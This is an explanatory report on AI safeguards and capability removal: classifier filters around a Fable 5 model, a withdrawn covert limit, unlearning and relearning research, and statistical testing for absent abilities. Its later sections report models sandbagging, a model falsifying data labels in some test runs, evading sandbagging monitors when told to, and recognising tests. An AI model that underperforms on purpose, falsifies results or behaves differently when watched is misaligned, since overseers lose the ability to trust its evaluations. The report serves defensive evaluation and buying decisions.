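At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, and it is an average over very different customers. An accounts office might hardly ever see a block, while a security team could see one in most sessions.

Biologists were affected most, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In testing, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Everyday health questions now mostly get through, but the filter still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and drug development.

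Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could also expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends the broad filters by arguing that users were never going to get Mythos. Without the filters, he says, they would have had Opus all the time instead of 5 per cent of the time. This is a good reply to someone deciding whether to use Fable at all, but it is less reassuring to a buyer that has to test its system, because a service that switches between two models needs tests of both.

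### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5's filter for frontier AI development at first worked differently from the others. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the system card's original wording. When the service detected a request to help build a leading language model, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or applying a small amount of extra training.

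Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent only their proportionate share of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30 per cent of their requests.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy on only one page of a 319-page document, and the launch announcement listed the other three subjects but not this one. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes an immediate backlash from open-source researchers, AI safety experts and former Anthropic employees. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Much of the complaint was about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert finds the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating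 but accepts that Anthropic is entitled to impose them.

Anthropic had practical reasons for hiding the limit. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that automated attacks often improve by learning which attempts the filter blocked, and a hidden limit withholds that information. But the essay also notes that users can't report a false alarm they never see, so the developer loses the complaints that have helped it correct earlier filters.

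The company apologised the day after the launch and soon made the limit visible. Flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model with a notice, and API customers get a reason for the refusal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives because of continuing changes to the classifiers. More false positives would be a real drawback for a buyer, but usually an acceptable one.

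If a provider doesn't disclose that it is limiting a model, buyers can misread their own tests. Suppose the invented software company tries an agent on a difficult job and gets poor results. The model may lack the skill, the harness may be badly built, or the provider may be limiting the model. The company could spend a month rewriting prompts to fix a problem that only the provider can fix. A buyer that wants the model to lack a skill may take weak answers as evidence that it does, when the provider could restore the skill by changing a setting.

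Publishing a general policy isn't enough to prevent this, because the buyer also needs to know which answers the policy affected. The contract should require the service to list every subject on which it withholds or weakens help, and to mark each affected answer. The council's supplier buys its model from another company, so the contract should also require the supplier to pass on those marks. Compliance is hard to check. A tester can compare the agent's results on the same task with and without wording that suggests a restricted subject, but this could miss a narrow intervention.

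### What a filter can support in R3

A supplier that uses a filter can support the claim that, on a stated date, the service let through no more than a stated share of an agreed set of requests when reached through a particular account with particular settings.

The filter is separate from the weights, so anyone who steals the weights can run the model without it. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Any claim that the public cannot get at the withheld ability would then no longer hold. R3 as the council wrote it would still hold after a theft, because people using the clerk's screen would still reach the model through the filtered service, but it would fail if a settings change turned the filter off.

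Filters change often, and users can't tell from a model's name which filter is running. Fable 5 had a new cyber classifier when it returned on 1 July. The August biology update reached Anthropic's own platform before the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so for a time Fable 5 customers had different filters depending on where they bought it. R3 should therefore name the seller as well as the account. Because each change voids R3, a council that started with Fable 5 in June and took each new version would have had to repeat the three-week tests for part (b) in July, September and November.

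Anthropic's cyber filter also allows too much for this council. Anthropic intends it to allow ordinary programming and debugging, but part (b) forbids any program code that runs. The supplier therefore needs a second filter that rejects notes containing code. This is easier than recognising attack code, because a note to a clerk about an invoice never needs to include a program.

Fallback to Opus 4.8 should be off. Anthropic's automated attacker got Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent of a set of tasks, and Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of the same set. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Fable's filter is meant to withhold the stronger model's skills, so ordinary hacking advice from Opus need not count as a failure of that filter, though it would breach R3. Even Fable's 5 per cent is above R3's limit of 1 in 100, although the council's attackers would have less skill and a much narrower channel.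 They could still copy an expert's published bypass, so the tester should try the public ones.

The monitoring that supports the filter can conflict with R2, which forbids the model service to keep invoices after replying. Anthropic began retaining all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to help it detect attacks spread over many requests. Retention is still the default for Fable 5.2, but eligible customers can use the model without it, and Anthropic is developing a system that stores the monitored data on the customer's own infrastructure. The council's supplier would have to use one of those arrangements or choose another model.

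The council should get the provider's written permission before testing, because a provider may suspend an account that sends attack requests. The council can use the tests to answer some of its questions.

| Question | What the council can test | What it must take on the supplier's word |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter stop forbidden requests? | Submit the agreed requests and known bypasses through the real account | The results of private red-teaming |
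| Does it stop legitimate work? | Run past invoices and count the blocks | How often it blocks other customers |
| Does the account have the standard safeguards? | Submit requests that a standard account should refuse | Who holds less restricted accounts, and how the provider vets them |
| Which model answered? | Read the model label and any fallback record | That the label is accurate and nothing has secretly weakened the answer |
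| What could the model do without the filter? | Nothing, through a filtered account | The results of unfiltered tests, and how well the provider protects the weights |

Independent testers can reduce how much the council has to take on trust. Anthropic gave AISI the launch version of Fable 5's cyber filters and published AISI's finding of a partial bypass. That finding is better evidence than a supplier's assurance, but the council would still have to find out whether its own service uses the filters AISI tested.

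## Removing an ability from the model itself

If the invented council met R2 by running a model with downloadable weights on its own server, the download would not include the provider's cyber filter. If the council also wanted free-text notes, then to meet part (b) of R3 it would need either its own filter or a model that lacked the skill.

Developers have tried to produce a model that lacks a dangerous ability by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, by confining what the model learns from that material to weights they can delete, and by unlearning, which tries to remove the ability after training. Researchers judge these methods mainly by relearning tests, in which they briefly retrain the model to see whether the ability returns. If it does, the method had mostly hidden the ability rather than removed it.

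### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. If the collection contains almost nothing about a subject, the model has little to learn it from.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without biology texts that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searches the training documents for technical terms, which a language model had collected from about 24,000 scientific documents. About 92 per cent of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further review, and a small classifier decides which of the rest to drop. Running the whole filter took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version,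 they skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught, which was more than 8 per cent of all documents.

They measured the result with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons and cyber attacks. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on its biology questions, against 25 per cent for random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the model never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' unrelated abilities.

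O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens of text over 10,000 training steps. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after training. But the attack took only 17 hours on two processors and used about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training, so a well-funded attacker could go much further.

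Ordinary customisation is a more likely problem for the council than an attack. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of weapons-related biology after the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. The same harmless training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on old invoices could therefore accidentally restore a suppressed skill.

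Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because random guessing scores 25 per cent and the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. The unfiltered model knew so little about these weapons that the experiment reveals little about removing such knowledge from a model that has more of it. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

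The researchers' most accurate filter on artificial test documents was a classifier built from a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filtering. A supplier's figure for the accuracy of its classifier is therefore poor evidence about what the trained model knows.

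Dropping whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as dropping documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also worked better on larger models. For the largest, it caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, meaning the model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. An attacker might need less than 7,000 times the effort to restore the ability, because the filtered model already has the general language skills that an untrained one lacks.

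Some commercial developers filter their data too, but buyers can learn little about how. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that large developers keep the details secret because of competition and copyright concerns. None of these filters targeted attack code, so a supplier answering R3 could not rely on them.

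### Confining knowledge to weights that developers can delete

A filter misses some dangerous text and flags some harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 per cent of hazardous biology, only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering also produces one model with one set of abilities, so a developer that wants a second version for vetted biologists needs another training run.

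*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced an alternative. Training adjusts a model's weights to make each text easier to predict, using the gradient, a list of how the prediction error changes with each weight. Gradient routing controls which weights each text can change. If text about viruses changes only one small group of weights, the developer can later set that group to zero and remove much of what the model learned from that text.

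Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tested it by trying to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small share of the weights in every layer. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, it could use all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved ones changed. On some of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

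Labelling errors do less harm with this method than with a filter. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too. The researchers measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller bilingual model after leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

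In the Wikipedia experiment, it took 92 million tokens of biology to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. A model trained with strict filtering needed the same amount, while one treated with RMU, a method of unlearning after training, needed only 13 million. The first model required about 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general performance.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their system, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. They trained a model with 800 million weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so one training run produces 16 versions. Deleting a module removed its subject about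 as well as filtering did, with little effect on general performance. Making five of those versions by filtering would have taken five times as much computing.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 on cybersecurity text means that the model predicts it as well as an ordinary model does, and 0.6 means that it predicts it only as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training. When the researchers labelled only half the data, GRAM's average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering. A model with a ratio of 0.60 can still predict much of the text, largely through ordinary grammar and vocabulary, and the ratio doesn't measure whether the model could write a working exploit.

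Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text, but in the 800-million-weight experiment, about half the batches of restricted text could change the general weights too. The relearning test used only about half a million tokens. GRAM matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, but Roland and colleagues don't know whether the training that turns a raw model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

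### Unlearning with RMU

A developer who does not want to pay to retrain a finished model can instead use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP questions. RMU alters the model's activations at chosen layers, using a forget set of texts about the unwanted subject and a retain set of ordinary texts.

For each token *t*, let *h*(*t*) be the model's current activations and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) its activations before unlearning. RMU chooses a random direction *u* and a length *c*, then adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of two terms:

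- forget term = average over the forget set of Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖<sup>2</sup>
- retain term = average over the retain set of Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*)‖<sup>2</sup>

The forget term measures how far the model's activations on dangerous text are from a fixed random pattern. Reducing it pushes the activations towards that pattern whichever dangerous text the model reads, so the later layers get little useful information. The retain term penalises any change in how the model processes ordinary text.

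Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations for "virus" are (3, 1) and the random target is (0, 10). The forget penalty for that word starts at 3<sup>2</sup> + 9<sup>2</sup> = 90 and falls to zero if unlearning moves the activations to the target. If "invoice" appears in the retain set, its penalty starts at zero and rises with any shift from its original activations.

Neither term in RMU's loss requires the model to lose the facts about viruses. RMU only has to stop the usual activations from appearing, and a small change elsewhere in the network may be enough.

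### Why the knowledge came back

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model answered 57.6 per cent of a set of WMDP cyber questions correctly. After RMU it answered 28.7 per cent, close to the score expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained it on 80 per cent of the facts RMU was meant to remove and tested it on the other 20 per cent. Its score rose to 54.6 per cent, recovering about nine-tenths of the loss. Because the retraining facts did not include the answers to the test questions, this recovery strongly suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

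RMU also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 65.1 to 52.8 per cent, even though retraining could remove the protection RMU provided.

Łucki and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of examples unrelated to the unlearned subject restored much of what unlearning had suppressed. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several unlearning methods on facts about celebrities, then retrained the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions. In the worst case, a model that had got every tested question wrong after unlearning answered 64 per cent correctly after retraining. The scores with RMU were lower, at 14 and 24 per cent on two models. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, so those smaller recoveries may not reflect restored knowledge.

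*Erase or Hide?* also estimated how much each neuron, or single value in the network's activations, pushed the model towards or away from the answer it was meant to forget. Unlearning mostly left the pushes towards the answer in place and added new pushes against it. In the paper's explanation, further training can disturb these new pushes and bring the old answer back.

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, shows why checking a model's answers isn't enough to verify that it has lost an ability. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they retrained both on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle.

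Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed unlearning research up to the middle of 2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and concluded that no method they covered reliably achieves true forgetting. By their demanding standard, the unlearned model must be equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data. Weaker methods that only suppress an ability might still stop a casual request for attack code from someone who can only type into the clerk's screen and so cannot retrain the model. Suppression gives much less protection once the council has the weights on its own server, where an intruder or a careless contractor could retrain them.

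### Newer ways to make unlearning last

In the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues also found a possible remedy. They trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle. It gave almost the same answers as the oracle and was just as slow to learn Korean. It had none of the old weights in which Korean was hidden. This kind of training, called distillation, also worked when the imitated model had been through ordinary unlearning.

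Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and *N* for random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβ*N*.

UNDO damages a model by shrinking its weights and adding a little noise, then trains it to imitate the undamaged model. The number α sets how much the weights shrink, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its old value before the noise is added. A higher α makes the removed ability harder to restore, but this training takes longer.

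In models with 100 million weights, UNDO's strongest setting resisted relearning as well as perfect data filtering did, while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to retrain from scratch. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to restore but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 points on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the Gemma result was weaker because they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015 per cent as much text as its original training.

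*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for choosing which weights to change, intended to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. At each step, the method calculates which way each weight should move to weaken the unwanted ability and which way it should move to preserve the others. Unlearning changes a weight only if the two directions agree.

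MUDMAN also trains a copy of the model to recover the unwanted ability, then uses it to work out what to change in the main model. The researchers think this helps because a hidden ability becomes active again in the copy, which makes it possible to locate. MUDMAN beat an earlier method, TAR, by 40 per cent after a fixed amount of retraining. However, the researchers left out TAR's first step to simplify the comparison, and they tested MUDMAN only on models with at most about 1 billion weights.

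Two of the same researchers, Sondej and Yang (2025), later found in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that the rule did not prevent all the damage. When they made a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", its recall of Madrid as the capital of Spain weakened 84 per cent as much as its recall of Paris. Unlearning had mostly affected patterns that the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital city. Training on any text about capitals could repair those patterns and restore the model's recall of Paris.

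CIR therefore finds the patterns that recur across many texts and removes them from the calculation before changing any weights, so that what remains is more specific to the unwanted fact. Sondej and Yang stop unlearning when the model's error on ordinary text has risen by 0.1 per cent, because they found that retraining could usually reverse unlearning done after that point. CIR took less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

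They report that CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by 30 times as much as the best rival method on cyber questions, and 80 times as much on biology. These ratios are large partly because the rival achieved almost no lasting reduction. The test sets used after retraining were also small, with roughly 33 cyber and 22 biology questions, a fifth of the 165 and 112 the researchers reported on.

Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the shared patterns come back. They divide a model's activations into independent directions and measure how much the activations vary along each one. If σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance along a direction and *T* the number of retraining steps, the share of unlearning that retraining reverses in that direction is approximately

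1 − exp(−*k*σ<sup>2</sup>*T*),

where *k* is a constant. With *kT* set to 1 for illustration, retraining reverses 98 per cent of the change along a direction with variance 4, but only 4 per cent along one with variance 0.04. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, which are the easiest to restore. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), concentrates on the others.

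MCU barely helped when added to RMU alone, lowering the cyber score after retraining from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. It helped more when combined with CIR, lowering the score from 37.2 to 31.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model's general knowledge was almost intact.

The table compares the methods. Their tests differ too much to rank them all, but RMU, CIR, and CIR with MCU can be ranked against each other because their results come from the same cyber test.

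| Method | What the researchers removed | Cost to other abilities | Retraining and its effect | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Biology related to weapons | None found on unrelated tests | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | 6.9 billion weights |
| Reserved weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology in Wikipedia | About 6% more computing for equal performance | 92 million tokens restored it fully | 254 million |
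| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Small | As resistant as filtering after 0.5 million tokens | 5 billion |
| RMU (Xiao and colleagues) | Cyber facts | MMLU fell from 65.1 to 52.8 | Score rose from 28.7% to 54.6% (originally 57.6%) | 8 billion |
| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | Korean; arithmetic; weapons-related facts | MMLU fell by 4.88 points on the largest model | As resistant as filtering in small models; partial protection in the largest | About 2 billion |
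| MUDMAN (Sondej and colleagues) | Python; biology related to weapons | MMLU fell by at most 1 point in the biology test | 40% better than a simplified TAR | About 1 billion |
| CIR (Xiao and colleagues) | Cyber facts | MMLU fell from 65.1 to 65.0 | Score rose from 20.2% to 37.2% | 9 billion |
| CIR with MCU (Xiao and colleagues) | Cyber facts | MMLU fell from 65.1 to 64.7 | Score rose from 25.9% to 31.6% | 9 billion |

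CIR and MCU have made unlearning much harder to reverse, but only for a narrow range of knowledge. Sondej and Yang started from only 203 cyber questions and acknowledge that making a model safe would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would first have to write a far better collection of dangerous material, and publishing it would be dangerous. The unlearning also carried over weakly to translations. When the researchers unlearned the English sentence about Paris, the effect was only 16 per cent as strong on the Russian version and 4 per cent as strong on the Portuguese version. If the council's supplier relies on unlearning, its tests should include requests in other languages.

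### The attempt with Claude Opus 4.7

The models in these experiments were small, but Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had also tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber skill of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. This means lowering that dangerous skill while leaving others as they were.

Scores on hacking exercises cannot show how much the attempt achieved unless Anthropic compares the model with a copy trained the same way without it. Suppose Opus 4.7 had scored 5 points below an older model. The attempt might have lowered its score by 5 points, or by 20 while general improvements raised it by 15. A lower score might also mean that the model had become more reluctant to attack, in which case someone with the right prompt could still get it to use the skill.

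Opus 4.7's break-ins at a real company, which Anthropic disclosed in July, are firmer evidence. They relied on basic techniques, so Anthropic may still have reduced the model's more advanced skills. But the model could plainly attack a computer, so a supplier using it could not meet R3 by claiming that it lacked the skill. Anthropic had promised only a reduction, which a buyer should not treat as inability.

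### Skills that overlap, and knowledge that returns by other routes

Removal works best when nothing the buyer wants depends on the skill. In one MUDMAN experiment, the researchers tried to remove Python programming and protected only the model's performance on Wikipedia text. The council could make a similar choice, because matching invoices requires no programming. Removing all programming ability would avoid the need to separate attack code from ordinary code, but it might also make the model worse at writing correctly formatted tool calls. The invented software company can't do this, because its agent needs much the same skill as an attacker. Roland and colleagues accept that when skills overlap this much, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

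A model can also use information that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, and their filtered models performed well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can supply the information, a malicious person could often find it without the model. The model may still save that person time by explaining a difficult document or adapting it to a particular target.

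An attacker could give the council's agent the missing knowledge by attaching a hacking manual to an invoice, then ask it to turn the manual into a program in the notes to the clerk. The model might be able to follow the manual even if it had never seen one in training. The fixed output fields in part (a) of R3 would stop the program from getting out, whether the model learned to write it in training or from the manual.

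The same weakness can be useful to a developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the dangerous knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only for trusted users. Access to that knowledge would then depend on an ordinary permission, which an administrator can inspect and withdraw.

A sufficiently capable model may be able to work out the missing knowledge from what it still knows, without needing a document. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, warns that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models improve, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution. This is especially a problem for cyber skills, because a model trying to break into a computer can run an attack, read the error message and try again, whereas someone making a biological weapon needs a laboratory. In the OpenAI incident, the models exploited a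 previously unknown flaw, so they can't have learned about it from their training data. Filtering out every published exploit would not have removed the programming and reasoning skills they used to find it. A supplier that claims to have removed hacking skill should therefore test its model with technical manuals, a working computer and time to experiment.

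## Testing whether an ability is absent

No number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks hacking skill, but a tester can use them to calculate how high its success rate might still be.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1 per cent, 300 attempts would all fail only 4.9 per cent of the time. A tester who sees 300 failures has therefore either been lucky or is testing a system with a lower success rate. By convention, testers reject any value of *p* that would give such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The values that remain satisfy (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.05, so

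*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean attempts, the exact limit is 0.99 per cent, which just meets the standard of at most 1 success in 100 attempts in part (b) of R3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean attempts.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accounts for this in one of its jailbreak tests by counting the model as successful only if it withstands all *n* attacks in a series. A buyer should ask for results in that form, with *n* at least as large as the number of attempts its own users could make.

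Small tests can miss rare behaviour. The system card reports that Apollo Research ran GPT-6 Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. A tester who stopped at 300 runs would have had about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause, Apollo found no falsification in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.015 per cent for that prompt.

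The council should fix the number of attempts in advance, because extending the test after seeing a success makes the evidence weaker than it looks. A tester who wants to allow one success needs 473 attempts to support the same 1 per cent limit. The supplier must also report every batch it runs. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a supplier that runs ten batches of 300 has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch to show the buyer.

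The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the tester tries 30 phrasings ten times each. If the outcome depends entirely on the phrasing, the tester has really made 30 attempts, and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent. For groups of *m* attempts whose results have a correlation of ρ, a common correction replaces *n* with

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.5, those 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5 per cent. The council therefore needs 300 different requests rather than a template filled in 300 times.

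A determined user is harder to test for, because the limit is an average over the requests the tester chose. If one phrasing in a thousand always works, 300 random attempts will miss it about three times in four. A user who learns from each refusal may find it, use it every day and post it online. A batch of prepared requests can put an upper limit on how often casual misuse succeeds, but the council also needs people who search for a way past the refusals.

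### Why a weak effort finds nothing

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's best performance. If the effort is weak, the tester may report that a skill is missing when it is only hard to bring out.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, even if nobody has found that prompt. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. The paper cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so even an innocent remark can stop a model from showing a skill it has. R3 goes further than the paper's definition,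 because its attacker may supply the ability, for example by attaching a hacking manual to an invoice.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well hidden abilities can be recovered. They trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one subject often recovered performance in others as well.

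Poor examples, such as solutions from a weaker model, often left the locked model far below its hidden level. When the researchers had no examples and could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Testers will have the same difficulty producing good examples for a model that is better at hacking than they are. This matters less for R3, because working examples of simple attack code are easy to find.

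Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models were hiding abilities, but AISI and its partners ran a harder exercise in which the testers had to find out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of them trained to sandbag, or perform below their ability on a test. One, Cedar, imitated a smaller model on most tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of tools used four-space indentation instead of two. Two of the other three models had distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning.

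A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers from transcripts, prompts and the models' activations. It judged one model correctly, suspected all three honest ones, and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team judged two of the five correctly, but it ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that training on one correct answer from the relevant test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, while training on different tasks did not.

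Training on a correct answer also raised the scores of some honest models, so a rise did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a buyer than to a developer investigating its model's honesty, because if one worked example turns failure into success, the supplier can't claim the skill is missing, whatever caused the earlier failures. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models across two games and one team of testers, so they don't estimate the method's reliability. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since built a model whose hidden ability withstood prompting and brief further training, so failing to find an ability by these methods is weaker evidence of its absence than the earlier studies suggest.

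A model can underperform without having motives of its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that careless training or a failed attempt at unlearning could cause this, and a dishonest supplier could train a model to fail tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Underperformance is also becoming harder to detect. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests, the model could do so undetected by monitors built to catch sandbagging. OpenAI has not reported that the model does this without instructions.

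One statistical check uses only the answers to a multiple-choice test. Guessing on questions with four options should give a score of about 25 per cent, so a much lower score suggests that the test-taker knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Guessing would produce a score of 10 out of 100 less than once in a thousand tests. Neuropsychologists use this principle to detect patients who exaggerate their symptoms. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so a score near 25 per cent does not rule out hidden knowledge.

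### Models that recognise a test

Test results may also mislead if a model can tell that it is being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The researchers asked the question directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

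A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the activations of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. A tester who sees only the answers would miss this difference.

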